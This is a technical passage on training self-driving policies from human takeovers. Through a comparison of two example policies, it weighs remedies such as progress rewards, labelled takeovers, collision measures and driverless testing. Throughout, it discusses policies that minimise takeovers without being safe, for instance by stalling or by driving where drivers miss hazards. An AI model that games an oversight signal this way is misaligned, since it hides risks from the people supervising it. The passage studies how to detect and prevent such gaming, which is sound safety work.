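Whether a learner can ignore takeovers depends partly on how engineers record them. Wayve's software recorded a takeover as the end of the episode, and RLIF records it as a reward of −1. Both make takeovers part of the task, so even an algorithm that normally ignores them will favor driving that avoids them.

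### What the remedies fix

Policies A and B provide a simple check on the proposed remedies. This table shows which policy each measure prefers:

| Measure per 1,000 km | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All takeovers | 7.4 | 4 | B |
| Takeovers plus a reward for progress | 7.4, same progress | 4, same progress | B |
| Takeovers without the unnecessary ones | 5.4 | 2 | B |
| Missed hazards, if something other than the driver detects them | 0.6 | 6 | A |
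| Hazards in a test without a driver | 6 | 8 | A |

**Rewarding progress** makes parking unattractive, provided the takeover penalty is not too large. It doesn't help to choose between two policies that both reach their destination, and it doesn't guarantee that a car keeps moving. Zhou and colleagues rewarded progress, yet the policy trained from random starting points often got stuck at the crossing. That policy averaged 0.05 points there, while the policy from the full method averaged 0.67, so the reward did favour the better behaviour. Training on badly chosen scenes had failed to find it.

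**Labelling the reason for each takeover** removes U from the formula. This keeps a policy from learning to speed or to satisfy one driver's taste, but it makes the comparison between A and B more misleading. A has 1.9 times as many takeovers as B when all are counted, and 2.7 times as many when only the necessary ones are. Ranking the two correctly also requires an estimate of p. Dividing A's 5.4 necessary takeovers by 0.9 gives six hazards, and dividing B's 2 by 0.25 gives eight.

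Deleting the unnecessary takeovers is also risky. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted stretches from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, if drivers often take over unnecessarily on open roads, deleting those recordings leaves the policy with fewer examples of open roads.

Zhu and colleagues' labels record how late each takeover was, which gives some information about the driver's attention. A driver who often reports stepping in at the last moment probably misses other hazards altogether. Labelling takeovers also worked better than asking people to compare pairs of recorded driving segments, even with at least as many comparisons as takeovers. On the simulated motorway, the policy trained on comparisons failed in 83% of drives, far more than the policy trained on labelled takeovers, even when the latter had no unsupervised drives to learn from.

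**Independent measures of collisions and near-collisions** count some of the hazards that the driver missed. If software could detect all of them, A would score better as long as the penalty for each was more than about two thirds of the penalty for a takeover. In practice, the software may miss the same hazards as the policy. If the car's sensors don't detect a pedestrian, the policy doesn't brake and the software doesn't record a near-collision.

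Hand-written safety rules are also a poor replacement for what drivers teach. Ren and colleagues tried adjusting the training targets with predefined costs and constraints instead of a scorer trained on takeovers. The policy then passed 71.9% of the scenes, barely more than before any post-training and less than after copying the takeovers directly. It passed 84.2% of the scenes that involved meeting oncoming traffic, the best result of any method, but it did not improve on unprotected left turns and got worse at handling cut-ins. Learning from takeovers and penalising collisions seem to work better together. In MetaDrive, further training with a collision penalty halved the crashes of a policy that had learned from takeovers.

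**Testing without a driver** measures H directly, because no driver is there to miss a hazard or take over unnecessarily. Li and colleagues tested HACO this way after every round of training. Such tests exposed both the car that drove off the road and the car that wouldn't set off, which could have looked excellent if judged by takeover counts.

On real roads, such a test is dangerous and slow. If hazards occur independently, distinguishing six hazards per 1,000 km from eight with reasonable confidence takes about 14,000 km of driving with each policy. A simulator can cover that distance quickly, but it contains only the hazards someone has put into it.

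Ren and colleagues rebuild test scenes from takeover logs, and their scenes are much closer to real traffic than most simulated ones. But a takeover log contains only situations in which somebody stepped in. It would contain two of policy B's eight hazards per 1,000 km. The other six occurred during uninterrupted driving, so a test of B would have to draw scenes from there as well.
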